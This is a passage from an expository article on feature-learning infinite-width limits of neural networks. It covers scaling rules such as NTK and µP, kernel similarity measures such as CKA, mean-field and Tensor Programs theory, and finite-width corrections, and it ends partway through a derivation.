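# Feature-learning infinite-width limits and the consistency of learned features across network widths

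## Width, scaling rules and how representations are compared

A feature-learning infinite-width limit describes a neural network whose layers contain infinitely many neurons and which still changes its internal representation of the data as it trains. Nobody trains such a network, but the limit may make real networks easier to analyze. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* compares this to treating water as continuous in physics, where ignoring the atoms simplifies the calculation and still gives an accurate answer. If the limit describes real networks well, two wide networks of different widths should resemble each other after training, because both resemble the limit. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tested this on image classifiers and language models. Where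 wide networks are similar, what a researcher learns about the inside of a small model may also hold in a large one.

A network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each neuron's preactivation h is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. A fixed nonlinear function φ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns h into the activation φ(h). The weights start as random numbers, and the seed is the particular random draw. Training then reduces the loss, a measure of error on the data, by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps whose size depends on the learning rate η.

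Width, written N, is the number of neurons in a layer. In a convolutional image network, it is the number of channels, or learned filters, in a layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it is the dimension of the residual stream, the vector that runs through the model and to which each layer adds its output. It goes up to 12,288 in GPT-3. Vyas and colleagues widen their transformers by increasing this dimension, while keeping the number of attention heads fixed and the feedforward layers four times as wide as the residual stream.

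A sum over 10,000 neurons has a different size from a sum over 100, so anyone who changes the width N must also decide how to scale the initial weights, any constant multipliers and the learning rates. A parametrization is the rule for this scaling, and it determines whether a very wide network learns features.

### How the output scale decides whether features move

The smallest network that shows the effect has one hidden layer:

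h = W x / √D,  f = (α/√N) w·φ(h)

Here x is an input with D entries, W holds the N × D weights into the hidden layer, w holds the N output weights, and f is the output. All weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The number α sets the scale of the output.

Before training, each preactivation is of order 1. The sum w·φ(h) has N terms of random sign, which mostly cancel, so its size is about √N rather than N. Dividing by √N leaves an output of order α.

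The output's sensitivity to one preactivation is (α/√N) w φ′(h), which is of order α/√N. Gradient descent changes the neuron's incoming weights in proportion to this sensitivity, so the preactivation moves at a rate of order ηα/√N. The product of the sensitivity and this rate is the neuron's effect on the output, about ηα²/N. Since every neuron moves in the direction that lowers the loss, these effects add up across the N neurons to about ηα². For the output to change at the same rate at every width, η must therefore equal η₀/α², with η₀ a constant. The preactivation then moves at a rate of order η₀/(α√N).

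So the product α√N determines the scaling. The two most important choices of α give the following orders of magnitude (with η₀ = 1).

| Width N | α | Learning rate η | Output before training | Movement of one preactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1/√N = 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1/√N = 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

The network in the second row learns even though no single neuron moves noticeably. If 10,000 neurons each shift by 0.01 in a useful direction, the shifts add up to 100, and the factor 1/√N turns that into 1, so the output reaches its target. Researchers call this lazy training. In feature learning, which occurs with α = 1/√N, each neuron has to move by an amount of order 1 to produce the same change in the output, at any width.

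Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) make the same point in terms of time in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*. A lazy network fits its data in a time of order 1, while its preactivations need a time of order α√N to change appreciably. At N = 10,000 and α = 1, that is about 100 times longer than training takes, so training ends before the features change much. The researchers tested the boundary between lazy training and feature learning on networks with three hidden layers that classified images of clothing into two groups, varying α over eleven orders of magnitude. Test error plotted against α gave a separate curve for each width, but the curves coincided when the error was rescaled and plotted against α√N.

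The derivation above is a scaling argument about the start of training and doesn't guarantee where training ends. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, works through a three-layer version and gives the same caution. Karkada also shows that lazy networks are easier to analyse because their output is nearly a linear function of the change in their weights. The curvature that this linear approximation leaves out shrinks like 1/N. A wide lazy network is therefore equivalent to a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function.

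An example from Microsoft Research shows what a network loses in the lazy limit. It uses Word2Vec, a small model that learns a vector for each word. In the lazy limit, the vectors for American cities and American states are scattered at random. A feature-learning network of width 64 separates the two groups somewhat, and an infinitely wide one separates them clearly. Lazy training sometimes works better, though. On most of the image tasks that Geiger and colleagues tried, with 10,000 training examples, fully connected networks did better when lazy, while a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, did better when it learned features.

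Each regime has named parametrizations. Setting α = 1 gives the NTK parametrization, named after the neural tangent kernel defined below. Setting α = 1/√N, with the learning rate growing in proportion to N, gives the mean-field parametrization. The maximal-update parametrization, or µP, gives the same training trajectories as mean-field but places the constants differently. For example, under plain gradient descent, a layer with a multiplier of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 trains exactly like a layer with no multiplier, initial weights a tenth as large and a learning rate of 0.01. Karkada uses this equivalence to convert one scheme into the other. Values of α between 1 and 1/√N give intermediate behaviour at finite width, but at infinite width all are lazy except 1/√N itself. Values below 1/√N make training unstable.

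The defaults of software libraries, known as standard parametrization, fit neither description. They have no multipliers, draw initial weights with variance 1/N, and use one learning rate for all layers. (Vyas and colleagues write "SP" for the α = 1 case, which is really NTK scaling.) Karkada predicts that the outputs of such a network explode once it is wide enough. A convolutional network with PyTorch's default initialization did diverge at large width, though Karkada had to raise the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 to see this at practical sizes. At moderate widths, the defaults behave well enough that the problem can go unnoticed.

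### Comparing layers through kernels

Neurons in two trained networks have no natural correspondence, even when the networks have equal width, because swapping two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves a network's function unchanged. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) names this as a key difficulty in studying hidden layers. When the widths differ, such as 100 and 10,000, the neurons cannot even be paired one to one.

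The way round it is to compare inputs within each network, and only then compare the networks. The feature kernel of a layer records, for every pair of inputs, the inner product of their activations divided by the width:

Φ(x, x′) = (1/N) φ(h(x))·φ(h(x′))

Take a layer with four neurons and three inputs. Input A produces the activations (2, 0, 2, 0), input B produces (2, 0, 0, 2) and input C produces (0, 2, 0, 2). The inner product of A with itself is 8, which gives 2 after division by four. A with B gives 4/4 = 1, and A with C gives 0. The whole kernel is

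| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Reordering the neurons doesn't change these numbers. Duplicating every neuron doesn't change them either, because the sums and the width both double, and this is what makes kernels comparable across widths. Rotating the activations also leaves the kernel unchanged, though it can change which inputs a neuron responds to. For example, rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees turns A into (1.41, 1.41, 2, 0), B into (1.41, 1.41, 0, 2) and C into (−1.41, 1.41, 0, 2). The second neuron, which used to respond only to C, now responds equally to all three inputs.

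The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is built from gradients instead of activations. Write θ for all the weights together:

K(x, x′) = ∇θ f(x)·∇θ f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how far a training step on x′ shifts the output on x. During training, the output on x changes at a rate of −η times the sum, over training examples x′, of K(x, x′) times the slope of the loss at x′. For the one-hidden-layer network above, K is α² times the sum of two terms. The first comes from the gradients with respect to the output weights and is the feature kernel. The second comes from the gradients with respect to the input weights and is (x·x′/D) times the average over neurons of w² φ′(h(x)) φ′(h(x′)). In the lazy limit, K stays at its initial value. Geiger and colleagues measured feature learning by the relative change in K over training, and found that this too depends on α and N only through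 α√N.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, condenses the comparison of two feature kernels into one number between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into wide use. Let X be the table of activations of one layer, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron, let Y be the same for another layer, and subtract from every column its mean. Then

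CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine of the angle between the two centered kernels, if one reads each kernel as a long list of numbers. The score ignores permutations, rotations and an overall rescaling. It does respond to stretching some directions more than others, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted it to. They proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear map cannot tell apart any two full-rank layers at least as wide as the number of inputs.

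### The chance level of CKA

CKA can be high even when two layers relate the inputs to each other differently, which matters a great deal for studies of width. The layer in the example places B between A and C. A layer that gives A, B and C equally strong but unrelated activations has a kernel with 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so it contains no relation among the inputs. The CKA between these two layers is still 0.89. Most of the overlap comes from the diagonal, the similarity of each input to itself, which any two layers have in common.

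The covariance that appears by chance between two unrelated layers shrinks with more inputs but grows with more neurons. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated its expected size for n inputs and two layers of widths dₓ and d_y, whose activations are independent and have unit variance in every direction. Each entry of the matrix of covariances between the layers has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). This is small when n is large, but the matrix has dₓd_y entries, so the expected sum of the squares is dₓd_y/(n − 1), which they call the null interaction energy.

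With n = 1,000 inputs, the squared sample covariances between two layers of independent, unit-variance noise sum to about 10 at width 100 and about 100,000 at width 10,000. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) divides this sum by the size of each layer's own covariances, which also grows with width, but too slowly to cancel the increase. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) reproduces an approximation from earlier statistical work that reduces to d/(d + n + 1) for two layers of equal width d. Two layers of pure noise therefore score about 0.09 at width 100 and about 0.91 at width 10,000. Lowering the second score to 0.01 would take nearly a million inputs. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions than noise does, which lowers their effective width and therefore the chance level,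 by an amount that differs from layer to layer.

The inflation remains even when two layers share some real signal. For a simple Gaussian model of this case, Gröger and colleagues proved that widening both layers at a fixed number of inputs drives the measured CKA to 1, whatever the true value is. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier reported that wider networks learn more similar representations, but chance also raises the raw score as width grows. A rise in CKA with width therefore means little unless the number of inputs is known.

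One remedy is a debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the Gram matrices' diagonal entries. In tests by Murphy and colleagues, it stayed at zero for random matrices however many columns they had. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, recompute the score about 200 times, and count only the part of the original score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. This correction changed their interpretation of released vision and language models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that even a corrected score covers only the sampled inputs, unless those inputs determine the representation on all others.

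### Seeds, widths and repeated data

Vyas and colleagues distinguish two sources of difference between networks' outputs. Initialization variance is the spread across seeds at one width, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. Finite-width bias is the difference between narrow and wide networks that remains after averaging. Suppose that three networks of width 100, trained from different seeds, give a test image's correct label the scores 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, while networks of width 10,000 all give it 0.80. The narrow networks' scores vary little across seeds, but their average is 0.10 below the wide networks' score. To measure either quantity, Vyas and colleagues train every network in the group on the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differ.

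Agreement between networks' kernels also does not prove that the networks learned features. In the lazy limit, the NTK is the same for every seed and does not change during training, so infinitely wide lazy networks have the same kernel too. Agreement is more interesting when training has changed the kernels. The limit theorems show that infinitely wide feature-learning networks have such kernels and that these kernels do not depend on the seed.

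The last distinction is between online and offline training. In online training the network trains on each example once, so the loss on each new batch is measured on unseen data. In offline training it goes through the same examples repeatedly and can memorize them. Vyas and colleagues treat offline training separately because overfitting can cause large differences between widths. For online training they used a single pass through CIFAR-5m, which contains five million small images, and for offline training they used many passes through a random subset of 200,000 of them. They also used about a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, which is too small for a long single pass. They applied heavy random distortions to these photographs, so that a repeated one rarely looked the same twice, and treated the first few passes as online.

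## Why trained features become deterministic at infinite width

Under mean-field scaling, a network's output is an average over neurons whose weights start as independent random draws. An average of many independent draws hardly varies, so untrained wide networks with different seeds behave alike. The output still hardly varies between seeds after training, even though training makes the neurons depend on one another and an average of dependent quantities can vary a great deal. This is because the other neurons affect each neuron only through averages, which are themselves nearly the same for every seed.

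### Neurons as particles in a shared field

Four groups worked out this argument for networks with one hidden layer in April and May 2018. Take the one-hidden-layer network from the previous section with α = 1/√N. Write uᵢ for the incoming weights of neuron i and vᵢ for its output weight, and absorb the constant 1/√D into the input. Then

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ·x)

The order of the neurons makes no difference to this sum. All that matters is how many neurons have which weights, so the distribution ρ of the pairs θ = (u, v) describes the network completely, and an integral can replace the sum:

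f(x) = ∫ v φ(u·x) ρ(du, dv)

For a finite network, ρ consists of N points, each with mass 1/N, so the integral is the same sum in another notation. For an infinite network, ρ can be a smooth density.

Now suppose that training reduces half the squared error, ½(y − f(x))², averaged over the data, in steps so small that time is effectively continuous. The gradient with respect to one neuron's weights contains a factor 1/N. The mean-field learning rate grows in proportion to N and cancels it. Neuron i therefore moves according to

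dvᵢ/dt = ⟨(y − f(x)) φ(uᵢ·x)⟩
duᵢ/dt = ⟨(y − f(x)) vᵢ φ′(uᵢ·x) x⟩

where the brackets stand for the average over the data. The other neurons appear on the right-hand side only inside f.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, express this as motion through a field. Multiplying out the squared error gives each neuron an energy

Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′)

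and the neuron moves downhill on it. The term V(θ) = −⟨y v φ(u·x)⟩ is low for a neuron whose contribution resembles the target. The term U(θ, θ′) is the average product of two neurons' contributions, so it is high when both contribute the same thing. The target attracts neurons, in other words, and neurons that do the same job repel each other. Any particular neuron supplies only 1/N of the integral, so removing it would hardly change the field that the rest move in.

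If every neuron at θ moves with velocity −∇Ψ, the whole distribution flows like a fluid:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ))

The seed does not appear in this equation. A finite network obeys the same equation as an infinite one and differs only in its starting distribution, as Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) point out in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*. With N random draws, the starting distribution only approximates the intended one, and by the law of large numbers the approximation improves as N grows. Every infinitely wide network therefore starts from the same distribution and follows the same path ρₜ.

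Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also derive an equation for the network's output, which changes through the neural tangent kernel. This kernel has two terms, one of which is the feature kernel. Both terms are averages over ρₜ, so they are the same for every seed and change during training as ρₜ changes.

This derivation uses the exact average over the data, whereas real training uses a few random examples at a time. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) proved the limit for stochastic gradient descent with one random example per step. Each step moves a neuron by an amount of order 1/N, and the number of steps grows in proportion to N, so the noise from individual examples averages out too. The limit is deterministic even though the initial weights and the sequence of examples are both random. The paper also reports training networks to recognize handwritten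 digits and plots the distribution of their output weights. The histograms for 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons were nearly identical.

In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) proved a similar limit for a wider class of losses, mainly to show that if training of the infinitely wide network converges, it reaches the lowest possible loss. This result requires that the activation function has a suitable form and that the initial neurons are spread widely enough.

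Training can be deterministic without such success, as an example from Mei and colleagues shows. They trained 800 neurons, with an activation function that first falls and then rises, to separate two kinds of random points. One initial spread of the weights led to a low error and another to a high error, and the equation for ρ predicted both outcomes. So the infinite-width result can depend on the distribution of the initial weights, but not on the particular draw.

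### One gradient step by hand

Let the only training input be the number x = 1, with target y = 1, and leave out the nonlinearity. The output is then f = (1/N) Σ uᵢvᵢ. All the uᵢ and vᵢ start as independent standard normal numbers. Their products have random signs and average to 0 at infinite width, so the error is exactly 1. A single step with learning rate ½ (times the usual factor N) gives

uᵢ → uᵢ + vᵢ/2
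vᵢ → vᵢ + uᵢ/2

The new output is the average of (u + v/2)(v + u/2), which expands to (5/4)uv + u²/2 + v²/2. Since uv averages 0 while u² and v² average 1, the output is 0 + ½ + ½ = 1, which equals the target. The feature kernel, here the average of u², rises from 1 to 1 + ¼ = 1.25. The correlation between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights rises from 0 to 0.8, and none of these numbers depends on the seed.

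Individual neurons change in very different ways. One that starts at (u, v) = (1, 2) ends at (2, 2.5), while another that starts at (1, −2) ends at (0, −1.5) and no longer responds to the input. Under NTK scaling, the corresponding step would also reach the target, but each u would move by only about 1/√N and the feature kernel would stay at 1.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, give the rule for any number of steps in such a linear network. At every moment, each neuron's weights are the same mixture of its own two starting values:

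v = A v₀ + B u₀
u = C v₀ + D u₀

The output is (AC + BD)x, so four numbers describe the infinite network. Before training, A = D = 1 and B = C = 0. After the step above, B and C are ½. Yang and Hu used a version of this shortcut for larger inputs and outputs to calculate infinite-width networks for Word2Vec and for Omniglot, a test of learning from a few examples.

### Why hidden layers need a different argument

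The particle picture requires each weight to belong to one neuron. In a network with two or more hidden layers, a weight between hidden layers belongs to two neurons, and there are N² such weights. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) lists the lack of a straightforward extension beyond one hidden layer as a big disadvantage of the early mean-field constructions.

The obvious extension is to write each preactivation in the second hidden layer as an average, (1/N) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ, with random Wᵢⱼ of order 1. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the average has magnitude about 0.01 at N = 10,000, and every preactivation in the layer is zero at infinite width. Yang and Hu note that a network with this initialization does not move from its starting point. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same problem as vanishing signals or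 gradients. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gets around it by following representative paths of weights from the input to the output, and obtains a deterministic limit for any fixed number of layers. Other researchers avoided the problem by changing the initialization.

Practical networks initialize hidden weights with a variance of 1/N, which makes them √N times larger than in that average. The preactivations are then of order 1 and differ from neuron to neuron. Before training, the central limit theorem makes them jointly Gaussian, and each layer's covariances follow from those of the layer below, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains. The kernels of an untrained deep network are therefore deterministic. To show the same for a trained network, Yang and Hu had to keep the Gaussian matrix of initial weights in the calculation.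 They also found this initialization crucial to performance in their experiments.

### Which scaling rules let features move

Before calculating the limit, one has to know which scaling rules have a useful one. Yang and Hu study a family that they call abc-parametrizations. Number the weight matrices of a network with L hidden layers from 1 to L + 1. For each matrix,

- the network uses the weights Wˡ = N^(−aₗ) wˡ, where training adjusts wˡ,
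- the entries of wˡ start as Gaussian numbers with standard deviation N^(−bₗ),
- the learning rate is η N^(−c), with the same c for all layers.

Raising every a by some amount, lowering every b by the same amount and lowering c by twice as much leaves the training of the network unchanged. This is the equivalence between µP and mean-field scaling in general form. The standard choices, with the largest stable learning rate for standard parametrization, are:

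| | Standard (SP) | NTK | µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, first layer | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| a, between hidden layers | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a, output layer | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b, first layer | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b, all other layers | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement of features | N^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) | 1 |

The initial weights have size N^(−(a+b)). This size is the same across the three columns in every layer except the output layer, where µP makes it smaller by a factor of √N.

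The size of the output weights determines how far a hidden neuron moves after one update to a matrix between hidden layers. The gradient that reaches the neuron is about as large as an output weight, which is 1/N under µP. Each incoming weight changes by this gradient times the activation xⱼ at its other end, and the next forward pass multiplies that change by xⱼ again. Because the N products xⱼ² are all positive, they add up to about N, and the neuron moves by about N × 1/N = 1.

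Under standard parametrization the gradient is 1/√N, so with a constant learning rate the neuron would move by √N. A learning rate proportional to 1/√N would reduce the movement to 1, but the output would still explode. The N neurons would all move in the direction set by their output weights, and N contributions of size 1/√N add up to √N, or 100 at width 10,000. Only a learning rate proportional to 1/N keeps the output bounded, and then the features move by just 1/√N.

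Yang and Hu condense such calculations into an exponent r, defined so that the activations in the last hidden layer move by about N^(−r):

r = min(a_{L+1} + b_{L+1}, 2a_{L+1} + c) + c − 1 + minₗ (2aₗ + 1 if l = 1, otherwise 2aₗ)

The first minimum measures the gradient arriving from the output layer. The term c comes from the learning rate, −1 comes from the sum over N neurons, and the last minimum is set by the layer whose updates have the largest effect. For NTK, r = ½ + 0 − 1 + 1 = ½. For µP, r = 1 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 0.

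A parametrization is stable if the preactivations start at order 1 and neither they nor the output grow without bound as the width N increases. It is nontrivial if training changes the output at infinite width. "Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks" proves that every stable and nontrivial abc-parametrization falls into exactly one of two classes. If r = 0, training can change the last hidden layer by an amount that does not vanish at infinite width. If r > 0, each step changes the output through a fixed kernel, as in lazy training.

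A network could in principle learn features while its output followed a fixed kernel, so the theorem does not follow from the definitions alone. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer behaves this way if only its first layer trains. Yang and Hu exclude such cases by assuming that the nonlinearity is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU. They expect the result to hold for other nonlinearities but did not prove it.

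An abc-parametrization learns features exactly when it changes the feature kernel, so training in a feature-learning limit cannot only rotate the activations. The output in any such limit must start at zero, and it then stays deterministic. In the NTK limit, by contrast, the initial output is a random function of order 1, so two infinitely wide networks with different seeds have the same kernel but can still make different predictions.

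µP is the only stable parametrization in the family, up to the equivalence above, in which every layer changes as much as it can and the initial output weights also contribute to learning. In other feature-learning parametrizations, some layers stay at their initial values. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as "widely accepted" by now that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

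### Following distributions through training

Yang and Hu calculate these limits with a method called Tensor Programs. It breaks training into three operations: multiplying a vector of N entries by a random Gaussian matrix, applying a function to each entry, and averaging over entries. The vectors are a layer's activations and gradients, with one entry per neuron. For each vector x, the method tracks a random variable Zˣ that describes how the entries of x are distributed.

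Two of the rules are simple. If a function acts on each entry of x, the same function acts on Zˣ. If the network averages over entries, the average at infinite width is the expectation of the corresponding random variable, which is a fixed number. The network's output and every entry of a feature kernel are such averages.

Training changes the hidden matrix in a way that the method can follow. Suppose that each step uses one example. After t steps, the matrix is its initial value W plus t update matrices. Entry (i, j) of each update is the gradient at neuron i times the activation at neuron j, multiplied by −χ/N, where χ is the slope of the loss at that step. Applying an update to a new activation vector gives the old gradient vector, multiplied by −χ and by the average product of the old and new activations. This average is deterministic because it is an entry of a feature kernel. So although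 the update has N² entries, it only adds a known multiple of a vector that the calculation already contains.

The initial matrix W is harder. Each entry of Wx is a sum of N random terms, so one would expect it to be Gaussian, with a variance equal to the average of x². That is correct if x and W are independent. But backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, sends them back through the transpose Wᵀ, and the gradients then change the layer below. After one step, x contains a contribution from Wᵀz, where z is the gradient vector in the layer above. Multiplying by W again gives

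(WWᵀz)ᵢ = zᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² + (terms with random signs)

Each Wᵢⱼ² averages 1/N and there are N of them, so the first sum approaches 1. The remaining terms add up to Gaussian noise. Neuron i therefore receives a copy of its own earlier gradient zᵢ plus this noise. If backpropagation used an independent random matrix instead of Wᵀ, the products in the first sum would have random signs and the copy would vanish.

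In a nonlinear network, the copy's coefficient is an expected derivative that measures how strongly x responds to Wᵀz. After many steps, the neuron receives a weighted sum of many earlier gradients, and its preactivation is generally no longer Gaussian. The central theorem of Tensor Programs guarantees that these rules give the right averages at infinite width. With one hidden layer, there is no N × N matrix, so the law of large numbers is enough to calculate them.

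The exact calculation requires a lot of computation. With a quadratic activation function, for example, the expressions become polynomials whose degree doubles with every step. Yang and Hu could therefore check nonlinear networks for only a few steps. They compared the calculated losses with those of networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, each trained from 100 seeds, and found that the losses agreed more closely at the larger width.

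### The loop between kernels and neurons

In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) reach the same limit with methods from statistical physics. Their dynamical mean-field theory has an adjustable feature-learning strength γ₀, the reciprocal of α√N from the previous section. As γ₀ goes to 0, the network becomes lazy, and at γ₀ = 1 the theory reproduces the random process that Yang and Hu derived.

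The theory describes training with kernels instead of weights. Each layer has a feature kernel Φ, which now compares the activations on input x at time t with those on input x′ at time s, and a gradient kernel G, which compares gradients in the same way. Multiplying each layer's Φ by the G of the layer above and adding up the products gives the neural tangent kernel, which determines how the predictions change.

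The kernels are deterministic at infinite width because alternatives to the most likely set become vanishingly unlikely as the width N grows. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that, averaged over all initial weights, a set of kernels k has a probability density proportional to exp(N S(k)), where the function S does not depend on N. If S is 0.01 lower for some set of kernels than for the most likely set, those kernels are less likely by a factor of about 2.7 at width 100 and e¹⁰⁰ at width 10,000.

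Once the kernels are known, the neurons in a layer are independent draws from a single random process. The preactivation of one neuron is

h(x, t) = ζ(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ_{x′} [A(x, t; x′, s) + Δ(x′, s) Φ(x, t; x′, s)] g(x′, s)

Here ζ is the Gaussian random signal that reaches the neuron through the initial weights, and its covariance is the feature kernel of the layer below. The integral adds up all earlier updates. For each training example x′, the update depends on the error Δ, the kernel Φ of the layer below and the neuron's own gradient g. The term A corrects for using the same weight matrix in the forward and backward passes. The gradient g follows a matching equation, in which the covariance of the random signal is the gradient kernel of the layer above.

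So the kernels determine how the neurons are distributed, and averages over the neurons determine the kernels. The correct solution is the one at which the two agree. Bordelon and Pehlevan find it by repetition:

1. Guess all the kernels and work out the predictions that follow from them.
2. Draw random signals with the matching covariances and solve the neuron's equations for each draw.
3. Average over the draws to get new kernels.
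4. Move the old kernels part of the way towards the new ones (60% in their experiments) and start again.

For a network with three hidden layers, about 15 rounds were usually enough. When such a network was trained on ten images from CIFAR-10, its kernels matched the predicted ones almost perfectly from a width of about 500. The correction for the repeated use of W was also necessary. Without it, the theory underestimated how much the kernels changed in a linear network with five hidden layers and γ₀ = 1.5.

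With one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, the equations have an exact solution that extends the worked example. When training takes tiny steps, the feature kernel for x = 1 and y = 1 ends at √(1 + γ₀²). This is 1.005 for γ₀ = 0.1 and 1.41 for γ₀ = 1, whereas the single large step gave 1.25. The learned kernel therefore depends on the step size and output scale, but not on the seed.

### What the seed still decides

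At infinite width, the random seed does not affect the predictions, the feature and gradient kernels, or the distribution of neurons in each layer, but it does determine which neuron computes which feature.

| After the gradient step | Value at infinite width | Same for every seed? |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | yes |
| Feature kernel for x = 1 | 1.25 | yes |
| Share of neurons with u above 1 | 19% | yes |
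| Incoming weight u of neuron number 7 | a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1.25 | no |

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved a precise version of the last row for one hidden layer. As N grows, the weights of any fixed number of neurons become statistically independent of each other, even after training. All the neurons are trained on the same task, but each responds to the field of the whole population, which is the same whatever its neighbours do.

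### What the theorems hold fixed

The infinite-width results, including those of Yang and Hu for deep networks, describe a network whose width grows while everything else about its training stays the same.

- The training examples and their order do not change with width.
- The batch size is fixed. They work with one example per step and describe larger batches as a straightforward generalization.
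- The input dimension is fixed. A language model can satisfy this condition, because its vocabulary need not grow when the residual stream widens.
- The number of training steps is fixed.
- The number of layers is fixed.
- The initial weights are Gaussian, with the scaling that the parametrization prescribes.
- The slope of the loss varies continuously with the prediction, and the second derivative of the nonlinearity grows no faster than a polynomial. (The theorem about the two classes needs the narrower choice of nonlinearities described above.)

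Because the batch size and number of steps are fixed, only a finite number of examples influence the network as the number of neurons goes to infinity. Each example adds one update to a hidden matrix, and the calculation relies on the list of updates being finite. If the list grew with the width, small errors in the averages could accumulate.

Bordelon and Pehlevan make the corresponding assumption that the number of training examples and the training time stay fixed as the width N grows. They warn that the theory may fail otherwise, for example if the number of examples grows in proportion to N or the training time in proportion to log N. They call their technique "not entirely rigorous", but its agreement with Yang and Hu's theorem at γ₀ = 1 supports it.

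The theorems for one hidden layer treat time differently. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos let the number of steps grow in proportion to N, but each step shrinks like 1/N, so the total distance that a neuron can travel stays bounded. Mei and colleagues let the step size ε go to zero and assume that no example occurs twice. For bounded activation functions with sufficiently smooth averages, they prove that the loss of a finite network differs from the infinite-width prediction by at most

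C e^(CT) √max(1/N, ε) [√(D + log(N/ε)) + z]

with probability at least 1 − e^(−z²). Here T is the training time, D is the number of weights per neuron, and C is a constant that does not depend on N. When the step size is small enough for width to dominate, the bound shrinks roughly like 1/√N. But training for one more unit of time multiplies it by e^C, and keeping it constant would take a network about e^(2C) times as wide. Mei and colleagues do not expect a better dependence on time without further assumptions, since their theorem also covers unstable training. Frontier models depart from the theorems on exactly this point, because their width and training length grow together.

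The argument extends, with modifications, to Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the update to a hidden weight is a nonlinear function of gradients and activations instead of a sum of their products. The three operations above do not cover this case. However, the change in neuron i is still a sum over the N neurons j below it, and each term depends only on quantities that belong to i and j. If the learning rate for hidden weights is proportional to 1/N, the sum becomes an average, and the law of large numbers applies again. Growing depth requires a different adjustment, because in a network with a residual stream, independent contributions of order 1 from L layers would add up to about √L. Multiplying each contribution by 1/√L keeps the total stable. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth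 Neural Networks* reports that with depth-µP, an extension of µP to growing depth, features can continue to change even when the number of layers goes to infinity.

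## How far a finite network should be from the limit

The gradient step in the previous section gave an output of exactly 1 and a feature kernel of exactly 1.25, because an infinitely wide network starts with an output of exactly 0. With N neurons, the starting output f₀ is an average of N random products and misses 0 by about 1/√N. The error that the step corrects is then 1 − f₀ instead of 1. Carrying f₀ through the same algebra gives these means and standard deviations over seeds:

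| After the gradient step | Infinite width | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.995 ± 0.10 | 0.99995 ± 0.010 |
| Feature kernel | 1.25 | 1.243 ± 0.15 | 1.24993 ± 0.015 |

At width N, the mean output is 1 − 1/(2N) and the standard deviation across seeds is about 1.03/√N. Making the network 100 times as wide therefore reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 10 and the shift in the mean by a factor of 100. For a single network, the random seed matters much more than the shift in the mean. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, derive the same powers of N for deep nonlinear networks at any fixed strength of feature learning.

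### The expansion in powers of 1/N

Bordelon and Pehlevan start from the probability density of the previous section, which is proportional to exp(N S). The function S is called the action in physics, and it assigns a value to every possible set of kernels and predictions over the course of training. The feature kernel of the untrained example network is simple enough to show how it works. This kernel is q, the average of u² over N standard normal numbers, and its density over seeds is proportional to

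(1/q) exp(N S(q)), with S(q) = ½(ln q − q)

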